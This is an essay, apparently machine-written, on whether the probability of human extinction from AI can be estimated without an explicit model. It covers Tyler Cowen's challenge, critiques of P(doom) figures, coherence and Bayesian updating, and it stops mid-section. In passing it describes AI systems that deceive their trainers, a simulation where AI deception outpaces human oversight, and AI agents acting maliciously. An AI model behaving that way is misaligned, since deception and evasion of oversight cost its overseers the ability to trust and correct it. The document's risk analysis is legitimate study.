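# Can the probability of human extinction from AI be estimated without an explicit model of AI?

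## The demand for a model, and what would count as one

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began as forum shorthand, apparently in a 2009 comment, and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and several well-known researchers began to warn of disaster. Heads of AI companies, academics and journalists now give such numbers in interviews. Few of them derive the number from a written account of how the disaster would happen, and critics have asked whether a number without such an account deserves any weight.

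A probability of this kind is a credence, or subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An insurer can work out the frequency of house fires by counting them, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. A P(doom) of 0.1 therefore measures only how strongly somebody believes in the outcome, about as strongly as one would expect to draw the single black ball from an urn of ten. Most of the scenarios people have in mind involve superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

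Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists some of the estimates current in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, gives 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is reporting a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, considers the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and in 2024 he put it below 0.01%. LeCun's figure implies odds of more than 10,000 to 1 against, and Yampolskiy's about 10,000 to 1 in favor, so the odds differ by a factor of at least a hundred million.

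Some of this spread exists because people are answering different questions. "Doom" can mean that every human dies, that civilisation collapses but some people survive, or that humanity lives on but permanently loses control of its future (disempowerment). The economics writer Noah Smith told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he had earlier put total extinction at 0.1% and would have put civilisational collapse at about 1%. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave roughly even odds that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

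Time frames and conditions differ too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that he put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, while other people set no date. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving, and an even chance of killing everyone if it does, could report either 50%, the risk if it arrives, or 25%, the overall risk. Hinton has given two figures for the same question. He puts the chance above 50% on his own impression of the arguments, and at 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him.

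Changing the question, then, changes one person's estimate by a factor of between two and ten. That is much too little to explain the gap between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's. They disagree about the world, and a reader trying to judge which of them is closer to the truth will want to see how each arrived at his figure.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The best-known demand for a model came from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. He was already a sceptic before he asked for one. In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, before GPT-4 came out, he said he had never been convinced by stories in which AI rises up and destroys the world. He thought the systems of the time could not act on the physical world in the way those stories required, and that they predicted language and did not think at all.

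In March 2023 he made a more general argument in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that almost everyone now alive in America has lived in a period without radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that period. People at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had no real idea what would follow, and he argued that people today are no better able to predict what will follow AI. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of extinction, treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many.

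Cowen also explained the pessimists' view by arguing that destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe a world that ends than one that changes completely and remains coherent. He added that the longer people argue about the future, the gloomier they get. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and replied that we can't stay on the ground because the old stability is ending with or without AI.

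The history is hard to dispute, but ignorance alone does not justify Cowen's "pretty unlikely". Extinction includes every scenario that ends with everybody dead, unlike the release of a particular engineered virus in a particular year, which is a single scenario. A hundred such scenarios at 0.3% each, if no two of them can happen together, make 30%. To keep the total small, Cowen needs some reason to think that most possible futures leave people alive. Fire and the printing press supply a reason of sorts, since both brought upheaval but were worth having on balance. Cowen would still have to judge whether they resemble superintelligence closely enough to count, and he cannot settle that by being agnostic.

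A few weeks after declining the argument, Cowen asked for a better one. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he published his request to GPT-4 for the leading attempt at a canonical, refereed paper on the risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area). The paper should contain "a formal model or calibration of some sort" and work toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. Calibration, in economics, means choosing a model's numerical settings so that it reproduces known facts. GPT-4 named a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which fits the description. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He said that chatbots tend to invent references and seldom deny that there are any. He had also asked a number of people who ought to know, and one immediately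 answered "zero".

He wanted the paper mainly because he thought a high probability implies understanding. He wrote that if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80%, or even 30%, it must be possible to demonstrate the "basic mechanics and interlocking pieces" with a model. He added that people who believe the world is at stake should be obsessed with convincing scientists in the forms that scientists recognise, and that referees would give them a kind of feedback they do not get from online forums. He would accept a paper in a lesser journal, or a rejected paper posted online with its referee reports.

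He also asked what a young person should infer from the lack of such papers, while granting that it did not make the claims of extreme risk wrong. He was right to grant this. The lack of papers would be evidence against the claims if many modellers had tried to estimate the risk and kept finding it low, but in 2023 hardly anyone had tried, and much of the writing on the subject appeared on forums whose members did not care about journals.

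In May 2023 Cowen repeated the complaint on *EconTalk*, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. According to the episode description, which he reposted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain. In a comparison that people have quoted ever since, he said on the programme that anyone afraid of Covid or climate change can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and see how they perform against data, whereas about twenty years of serious discussion of extinction by AI had not produced a single model. He said he was inviting supporters of the idea to join "the discourse of science", not dismissing it, and that showing their models would let others see the assumptions and argue about them.

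### What people offered him

Many people thought the models already existed. Respondents to Cowen's request sent him three papers, according to *Where's the foom?*, a forum post from the weeks that followed ("foom" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement). One was Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. Other people listed economists' models of growth under automation. A sceptical commenter pointed out that those models end with a transformed economy and include no step in which the AI kills people.

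The post's author had spent several days searching for a suitable paper before Cowen asked, and agreed with him. The author thought a good simple model would be more useful than ten more blog posts because governments, lawyers and insurance firms could engage with it in detail.

Cowen said in an addendum to his request that the papers he had looked at were not close to counting as models. After people had pointed to Carlsmith's paper, he repeated on *EconTalk* that no model existed, so he seems to have wanted more than a chain of multiplied probabilities. One forum member built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. In it, the AI's alignment (how well its aims fit human ones) rises at first, then drops quickly once the AI becomes better at deceiving humans than they are at overseeing it. By the builder's account, the two of them agreed that the simulation was cool but was not evidence.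 That seems fair, because the collapse follows from the assumption that deception overtakes oversight, and the simulation gives somebody who doubts that assumption no reason to accept it.

Someone also opened a market on the prediction site Manifold, where users bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that an actual mathematical model of the risk had been developed. Only his acknowledgment counted, so the market measured what one economist would accept. It could have resolved to "no" even if a good model existed, because he might not have noticed it.

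If anything, Cowen now considers AI more important than he did before. In July 2026 he signed the statement "We Must Act Now". Four economists organised it and sixteen Nobel laureates endorsed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The full text, printed in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), specifies only one risk, large-scale job displacement. It doesn't mention extinction, so Cowen's signature isn't evidence that he has changed his mind about that.

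Signing the statement fits a little awkwardly with Cowen's 2023 demand for a model, because the statement has no formal model behind it either. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked it on similar grounds in a Cato Institute podcast, complaining that the signatories admit they do not know what AI will do and want to steer it anyway, without documenting a market failure that steering would fix. Cowen could reply that the statement describes what AI "may" and "could" do and assigns no probabilities. But he would then be conceding that a warning can be worth signing before anyone has modelled the danger.

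### Two claims inside the demand

Cowen's remarks contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person must commit to a model before giving a non-negligible probability of extinction. The second is that people who decline to give a model avoid criticism in debate by doing so.

A probability might need a model to be justified but not to be criticised, or the reverse. An experienced doctor may sense, without a model, that a patient is seriously ill, and be right to give that feeling real weight. Colleagues who disagree would find the judgment hard to criticise because it contains no reasoning steps for them to dispute. By contrast, someone who announces an unconditional 99.99% chance of doom, with no explanation, may need a model to justify such confidence. But critics can challenge the number without one, because it leaves only a one in 10,000 chance for all the ways humanity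 might survive, including the possibility that nobody ever builds the dangerous system.

The claim about commitment rests on Cowen's idea that high probabilities imply clarity, which is much more plausible for 99% than for 30%. To be nearly certain of an outcome, a person has to rule out the alternatives, and it is hard to see how to do that without some understanding of the process. Someone without that understanding could still give a 30% probability because they cannot rule the outcome out. An estimate of 0.01% also requires a model if 99% does, because the person giving it has to rule out nearly every route to catastrophe.

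The claim about criticism draws on his other complaint, that without a model nobody can see the assumptions. Whether that is true depends largely on what a person offers in place of a model. Cowen gave his own reasons for doubt in plain prose in the *Point* interview, and they were still open to criticism. He said that AI could not act on the world in the necessary way. By September 2026 Axios was reporting recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, though it added that the systems of the day could not yet bring about a loss of human control. Readers can see that these cases weaken his claim about AI's ability to act, even though he never put it in a formal model.

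### Five grades of explicitness

"Model" has several meanings in this dispute. An explicit model is a written account with stated assumptions from which the probability follows, so that others can change an assumption and see how the probability changes. A mechanistic model is an explicit model that sets out how developers build and train the AI and why it then acts as it does. People who ask for a model may want either kind, but they often get something that is neither. It helps to distinguish five grades of model.

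| Grade | What the author writes down | What a critic can work on |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | A probability | The number, and the author's record on other forecasts |
| Number with reasons | A probability and the considerations behind it | Each reason, though not how far it moved the number |
| Decomposition | A series of steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and their product | The choice of steps, and any single probability, with a visible effect on the product |
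| Formal model of the dynamics | Equations or a simulation of how quantities such as capability and oversight change over time | The equations, the numerical settings and the fit to past data |
| Mechanistic model | How developers build and train the AI, and why it then acts as it does | The account of training and behaviour, through experiments on real systems |

The press usually reports Musk's 20% without a reason for it. Smith explained his low figure for extinction by saying that humans are hard to kill off entirely and that species like ours rarely die out. A critic can dispute that reason, but cannot tell whether giving it up would move Smith to 0.2% or to 20%.

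The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio came close to a decomposition when he explained his own 20% in July 2023. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. Taking the second figure as exactly 50%, the two steps make

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

and one more factor of 0.8, for the chance that such an attack would end in catastrophe, brings the product to 0.20. That last factor is a reconstruction and not something Bengio stated. Still, a reader who thinks that humanity would repel nine attacks in ten can put 0.1 in its place and get 2.5%. Explicit models begin at this grade, because here for the first time the probability follows from what the author has written. The inputs remain credences, and nothing in the arithmetic shows where they came from.

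A formal model of the dynamics can settle questions that words leave open. One participant in the forum discussion of Cowen's challenge offered $300 for a model of a single issue, how much an AI gains in ability from each further unit of resources spent on improving it, and gave two examples of why the issue matters. In the computer game *Factorio*, mining machines produce the ore from which the player builds more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can also recompile itself to run more efficiently, again and again, and nothing dramatic happens because there is less to gain each time. Both are recursive self-improvement. The difference shows up once someone writes the process as an equation, for instance

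dC/dt = kC^a,

where C is capability, t is time and k is a positive constant. If a equals 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, capability goes to infinity in a finite time, at least on paper. If a is less than 1, growth falls further and further behind an exponential. The participant also proposed a test: run the model on the past, and if it predicts that a self-improving AI should have eaten us in 1982, do some more work on it.

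A mechanistic model also needs a theory of the thing being modelled. *Where's the foom?* compares the AI case with the fear at Los Alamos in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A commenter replied that the bomb physicists could base their calculation on an established science, whereas there is no general science of intelligence on which to base a similar calculation about AI. An AI that rewrote itself might also no longer have the design the modeller had analysed. The post's author answered that nobody at Los Alamos had waited for a theory of the bomb's effects on society before calculating, and that it should similarly be possible to model one core step of the AI process. So the two agreed that a complete mechanistic model was out of reach in 2023, but disagreed about how useful a partial one would be.

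### An epidemic and a ground sloth

Cowen's comparison with Covid shows which grade he was asking for. The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and follows them with three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N
dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how readily the infection spreads and γ how quickly people recover. Their ratio, R₀ = β/γ, is the number of people one case infects when everybody is still susceptible. If R₀ is above 1, the epidemic grows, and the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). That share is about 58% when R₀ is 1.5 and about 80% when R₀ is 2.

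These equations represent the virus as two numbers, and a modeller can use them without knowing any virology. They are a formal model of the dynamics but far from a mechanistic one, so anyone who holds them up as the standard cannot fairly reject a model of AI risk merely because it does not describe how the AI works internally.

The equations also don't produce a probability by themselves. If an epidemiologist thinks R₀ is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2, the model gives a 50% chance that more than 70% of people catch the disease, but that 50% comes from the epidemiologist's own credence about R₀. The exercise is worthwhile because epidemiologists can soon tell from case counts which value is nearer the truth, and can use earlier outbreaks of other diseases as a starting point before the first case. A modeller of AI takeover can write equations just as tidy, but will have trouble finding data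 to set their parameters, since no takeover has ever been observed, even on a small scale.

The comparison with climate science gives Cowen only limited support. Models of the atmosphere rest on physics and decades of measurement, but extinction by AI would depend heavily on how people and governments responded, and climate research is much weaker at predicting such responses. In the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane said that economists' estimates of how climate change will affect the economy a century from now are of very low quality, which he blamed on the difficulty of knowing anything that far ahead.

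A forum commenter replied to Cowen with an extreme example of the difficulty. Suppose someone ten million years ago had been asked for a mathematical model, testable against data, of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. (Strictly, the animals would be the apes from which both chimpanzees and humans descend.) The two groups lived on different continents, a sloth would have crushed an ape in a fight, and there was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extend. Anyone arguing for the danger would have had to make up stories, such as one in which the apes' descendants invent weapons. Humans did eventually reach the Americas, and hunting is one of the leading explanations for the extinction of the giant ground sloths.

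An observer at the time could have managed the lower grades. A bare number is always possible. To give reasons for the number, the observer could have cited what a lineage might do if it became good at planning and making tools. A decomposition would multiply the chance that such intelligence evolves, the chance that the animals with it cross to the Americas if it does, and the chance that they then hunt sloths to extinction. All three would be guesses. Equations for a formal model of predators and prey are easy to write, but the observed rate at which apes killed sloths was zero, and a model calibrated to that rate would have predicted no danger. A mechanistic model would have required a theory of how brains evolve.

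So a real threat can fail Cowen's test, and the more faithful the modeller is to the data, the worse it fails. This is a serious objection to treating the lack of a calibrated model as a sign of safety, but it gives much less support to a high estimate. Whoever chose the example already knew the outcome. Ten million years ago, an equally inventive observer could have told stories about the descendants of crows, bears or elephants, and nearly all of them would have been false alarms. An observer who worried about the apes would have been right, but it is not at all clear that any evidence available at the time justified putting the chance at 30% rather than one in a thousand.

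## Whether a probability needs a model behind it

Anyone watching the apes and the sloths could have named a number. The hard part was giving somebody else a reason to prefer it to a different number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can yet do this for extinction by AI. The two Princeton computer scientists don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments relying on the forecasts. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

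1. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability in only three ways: by induction from how often similar things have happened, by deduction from a theory of how the thing works, or by personal judgement.
2. Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to guide the forecast, and extinction by AI has none.
3. Deduction needs a reliable theory, and no theory of AI yields the number.
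4. Judgement still needs an inductive or deductive basis. Calling the number a judgement only spares the forecaster from explaining it.
5. So nobody can currently give a sceptic good grounds for any particular probability of extinction by AI.

The conclusion applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If it is right, neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy can justify his estimate (0.01% and 99.99%, respectively) to a sceptic.

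Induction works well for car insurers. They look at past accidents among drivers in the same city, narrow the group by age and type of car, and get estimates that might differ by 20% depending on the data they choose. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could also be classed with other failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from these cases only in degree. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

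The choice of class can matter enormously. The blogger Scott Alexander sets two counts against each other in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Of roughly a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed humanity. But a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for turning such counts into forecasts, gives the next case a probability of

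(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where s is the number of past cases that ended in the outcome and n is the number of cases. The inventions give 1/102, or about 1%, and the species give 13/14, or about 93%. Both counts are crude, and the fossil record seldom shows why an early human species disappeared. Still, anybody who prefers one of them has to argue for it, and that argument does most of the work that the base rate appeared to do. So it would be more accurate to say that AI has too many reference classes than that it has none.

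Deduction doesn't require past cases. A poker player who can see six cards, four of them hearts, knows that nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the next card completes a flush is 9/46, or about 20%. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption tenuous, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers them by citing the group's published forecasts of when AI will begin to improve itself and how large a jump in ability will follow. These are serious attempts at a theory, but a forecast of how capable AI will become does not by itself give a probability that it kills everyone.

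The premise about judgement allows that intuition has some value. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people often reason well without being able to explain how. But they argue that an intuition about extinction must still draw on relevant past cases or a sound theory, and if nobody has either, the intuition has no basis. They also argue that success in forecasting other things can't substitute for past cases or a theory.

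However, a critic can fault an extreme number, such as 99.99% or one in a trillion, without having a reference class or a theory or knowing the right number. The argument's premises are therefore a much stronger objection to any exact figure than to a rough range.

### The asteroid estimate

An event can have a well-grounded probability even if nobody has ever seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and small ones are much more common than large ones. In the simplest version of the estimate, the number of impacts per year with energy of at least E follows

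f(E) = kE^(−b),

where the constants k and b come from the small impacts. The same curve then gives a frequency for impacts larger than any on record. Next, physicists estimate the energy E* at which an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide, using data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions about the physics. The chance of at least one such impact in T years is

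1 − e^(−f(E*)T).

If, for illustration, f(E*) is one impact every 500,000 years, the chance of such an impact in any given century is about 1 in 5,000. Someone who doubts the result can examine the evidence on whether the curve continues to large impacts and whether E* should be higher.

A similar estimate for AI would start with a count of small accidents. The AI Incident Database collects these, but Narayanan and Kapoor, restating their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), write that its entries come from news reports, so it includes only what journalists chose to cover. Even with a better count, the modeller would have no curve for extrapolating from small accidents to a catastrophe. A large asteroid does what a small one does with more energy, but there is no established relation between the number of chatbots that mislead their users and the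 chance that an AI takes over the world.

A reader's comment under the 2024 essay raises a further difficulty. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so one can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI comes only from human effort, and companies try to make their systems controllable simply because customers want products that work, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case to estimate. A forecaster can still specify a level of effort and estimate the risk at that level, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But few people who give a P(doom) specify the level of effort, and a listener can't tell whether they have assumed that humanity will respond.

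### What a coherent number has to satisfy

Defenders of estimates made without an explicit model often reply that a credence is a measure of someone's state of mind, not a frequency or the result of a deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard betting definition: a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

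On this view a rational person's credences must be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Someone whose credences break these rules can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a race has two horses, one of which must win, and Anna gives each a 60% chance. She will pay £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the first horse wins, and another £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the second wins. The tickets cost her £120 and pay £100, so she loses £20 whichever horse wins. If she had given each horse 40%, a bookmaker could have bought the same two tickets from her for £80 and collected £100. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose credences are coherent.

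Coherence restricts what people can believe about AI. For example, it rules out giving extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100, because extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100. The view usually also requires that when people become certain of a new fact, their credence in extinction should become their earlier credence in extinction given that fact.

But coherence doesn't require the number to match anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory of belief permissive, since a person could be certain that one particular sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. Ordinary beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, but coherence provides no comparable test for credences.

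It also provides no reason to adopt somebody else's credence. Philosophers have a formula for deferring to an expert,

P(A | pr(A) = x) = x,

where P is your own credence and pr is the expert's. If the weather forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and you regard her as an expert, you give it 10% too. The formula takes effect only after you have decided whom to regard as an expert. Bengio's 20% and LeCun's figure below 0.01% can both be coherent, both men are eminent in the field, and nobody can adopt both numbers.

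Rejecting probabilities for one-off events, as some critics would, has an implausible consequence. If probability is only observed frequency, a coin that is tossed once and then melted down had a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it was. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and that their objection to the AI numbers is empirical. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode from the following week, dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian basics. That criticism doesn't apply to them, because they don't reject subjective probability outright.

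### Alexander on uncertainty

In a 2023 reply to Cowen's essay on radical agnosticism, Alexander accused him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, the situation would be about as uncertain as possible, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

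Alexander also considers whether Cowen meant that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us or settle on Venus. Listing a hundred such possibilities wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because they are neither equally likely nor equally specific. Cowen also can't treat something as having no chance just because it hasn't been proven. Alexander recalls that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

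These arguments work well against anyone who mistakes ignorance for safety, but they don't support Alexander's own estimate in the post, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. The nearest he comes to a general rule is that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode from June 2024, attacks that rule, and his own point about the starship shows what is wrong with it. Someone who knew nothing about AI could divide the future into "everybody dies" and "somebody survives" and give each a half. They could also divide it into "everybody dies", "civilisation collapses but some people survive" and "neither", and give each a third. Total ignorance gives them no reason to prefer either division, so it can't determine the probability of extinction.

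Scott Alexander would probably answer that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he writes that people balk at 50% for AI because they already know quite a lot. They know, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Starting from this knowledge is sensible, but it leaves nearly all of the disputed range of probabilities open.

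Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the fallacy themselves. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, though they don't infer that AI is safe. A reader objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Anyone who says a policy raises a risk is comparing the probability with the policy to the probability without it, and if there are no grounds for estimating either, the comparison needs some other support. Their main defence is that the burden of justification falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, but this is a political principle with no bearing on how likely extinction is.

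### What a number leaves out

In the 2024 essay, Alexander defends giving probabilities as numbers. If a space agency's experts think people probably won't reach Mars by 2050, it helps to know whether they mean 5% or 25%, and a word like "unlikely" could mean either. He also denies that a probability has to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased if you don't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

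The two coins differ in how evidence should change their probabilities. Suppose each lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or about 92%. The initial 50% doesn't show how the person giving it would respond to evidence, but an explicit model would. Alexander is right that we can ask people how they would respond, but they have to be able to answer. His own estimate had changed to 20% by 2024, this time for extinction before 2100. Neither essay explains how he reached his estimate, so readers can't tell how much of the change is due to the deadline and how much to new evidence.

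He has a stronger argument against demanding a model for everything. More than one model usually applies to a problem, and people have to decide informally how far to trust each, so every final probability contains some judgement that no model produced. Even the asteroid estimate does, since somebody had to decide that the curve could be extended. Requiring a probability to come entirely from models is therefore too strict, but it doesn't follow that a probability with no model is as good as one that uses judgement only to weigh or extend models.

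Molly Hickman (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for Metaculus, a site that collects and combines forecasts. When Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, the combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while press headlines gave readers conflicting impressions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were useful without a published model. But the forecasters were considering a familiar kind of war, had new information every week, and would learn the outcome within 13 months.

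Her example about AI is more helpful, partly because it contains a mistake. One person puts extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and moves up to one in a thousand. The second had given it 80% and moves only to 10.2%. Hickman says that these changes show where the two of them disagree, and they do. But the first person was incoherent from the start. The overall probability of extinction can't be smaller than the probability of extinction by way of the attack, which is

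0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is already ten times the one in a million they began with. A person who starts there and gives the attack a 1% chance can rise to one in 10,000 at most. Readers can find this slip only because Hickman wrote down what each person would believe if the attack happened. Had she given only the two starting figures, there would have been nothing to check.

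### From measured facts to the final figure

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the most pointed complaint about missing models. It accepts research showing that AI systems can deceive their trainers under laboratory conditions, and that training a system on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely, but objects that no model connects these findings to a figure like 15% for extinction. Like Cowen, it contrasts this with Covid, where the eventual deaths showed whether models built on hospital data were accurate.

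The essay's older example is John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, people could have used the records to show that he was wrong. There is no such check on someone who raises P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% because they have thought of a new route to disaster.

The complaint about the missing connection seems right, but the essay goes too far in claiming that such a credence can't be wrong about the world and so gives us no information about it. One dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain either, but people still criticise the forecaster if she ignored a storm on the radar. Critics can likewise fault someone's P(doom) for neglecting evidence that the person should have considered, though they usually can't say by how many percentage points that evidence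 should change the estimate.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why evidence about present systems may leave people so far apart. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, states that

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is on one theory divided by how probable it is on the other. If two theories of AI predicted everything seen so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay where they were. Say that one theory gives doom a 90% chance and the other gives it 1%. A person who gives the gloomy theory nine chances in ten arrives at

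0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811,

and a person who gives it one chance in ten arrives at

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099.

Two people have seen the same evidence and made no error, yet one gives a probability of 81% and the other 10%. This doesn't happen with asteroids, because routine observations keep separating good theories of orbits from bad ones.

A commenter objected that the inhabitants of a planet no meteor had ever hit could still use physics to work out the danger if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. He thought that a sufficiently patient reasoner could likewise settle the AI question from everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. The post's author replied that the planet's inhabitants would agree on the physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism, and that more data won't help unless the rival theories predict different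 data.

The post shows what follows if the theories fit the evidence equally well, but not that they do. Two theories that disagree about whether AI will kill everyone probably also disagree about some smaller, earlier event. The post's remedy relies on this. It proposes that the rival camps agree in advance on an event that would precede catastrophe, such as an AI acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. They would then have begun to write a model together, even if they never agreed on the probability of extinction.

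### Belief, justification and action

Much of this dispute comes from conflating having a credence, being justified in it, and being entitled to have other people act on it. A person can have a credence without a model, because all it takes is a disposition to bet or choose in a certain way. The credence doesn't have to be exact either. Cosmos Institute claims that Bayesian probability demands precise numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for people whose buying and selling prices for a bet differ. Somebody might pay up to 2p for a bet that returns £1, refuse to sell it for less than 20p, and have no opinion about which price in between is fair.

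Justifying a credence requires more, because the person's evidence has to support it. A tacit model can be enough. The experienced doctor's hunch deserves weight because she has seen thousands of patients and found out what happened to most of them. Nobody has had that training for judging extinction, but people can still justify a rough credence. Someone has good reason to stay away from both 0 and 1 if they know that technologies have not destroyed the world so far, find some of the arguments for danger hard to answer, and see well-informed people disagree. They can also justify a credence of several percent without a written model, contrary to what Cowen's demand suggests. But they can't justify choosing 20% over 10%, because no one has tested whether they can tell the two apart by intuition. For that they would need to set out the steps, if only to check whether their own numbers are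 consistent.

Other people can't inspect a tacit model, so anyone who wants them to act has to offer something they can examine. How explicit it must be depends on the action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing a technology humanity might not survive warrants investigation and precautions. An article in Lawfare observes that governments often have good reason to regulate without fully quantifying a risk. Research funding and early-warning systems would be worth having whether the chance of extinction were 1% or 30%, so reasons in plain prose for thinking the chance isn't tiny are enough to justify them.

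A call to halt AI development, however, needs an explicit model if it rests on a calculation that weighs a small probability of extinction against billions of lives. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 1% risk can seem to require drastic measures in such a calculation, while many policymakers would see little difference between 1% and 0.01%. An explicit model lets people who put the risk at 0.01% check whether the recommendation still holds with their estimate.

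## Estimates made without a model of AI

Few published probabilities of extinction allow that kind of check. The estimates come from counting past cases, polling researchers or running forecasting tournaments, none of which requires describing how an AI would work. They could still be informative, since researchers and forecasters may have picked up something about the danger that nobody has written down.

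### Counting past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several, and worked out what each would predict if superhuman AI were an ordinary member of it. He offered the results as priors, meaning starting points that a forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about AI, and he described the exercise as rough and non-academic. These are his figures for extinction or, in the case of products, serious failure:

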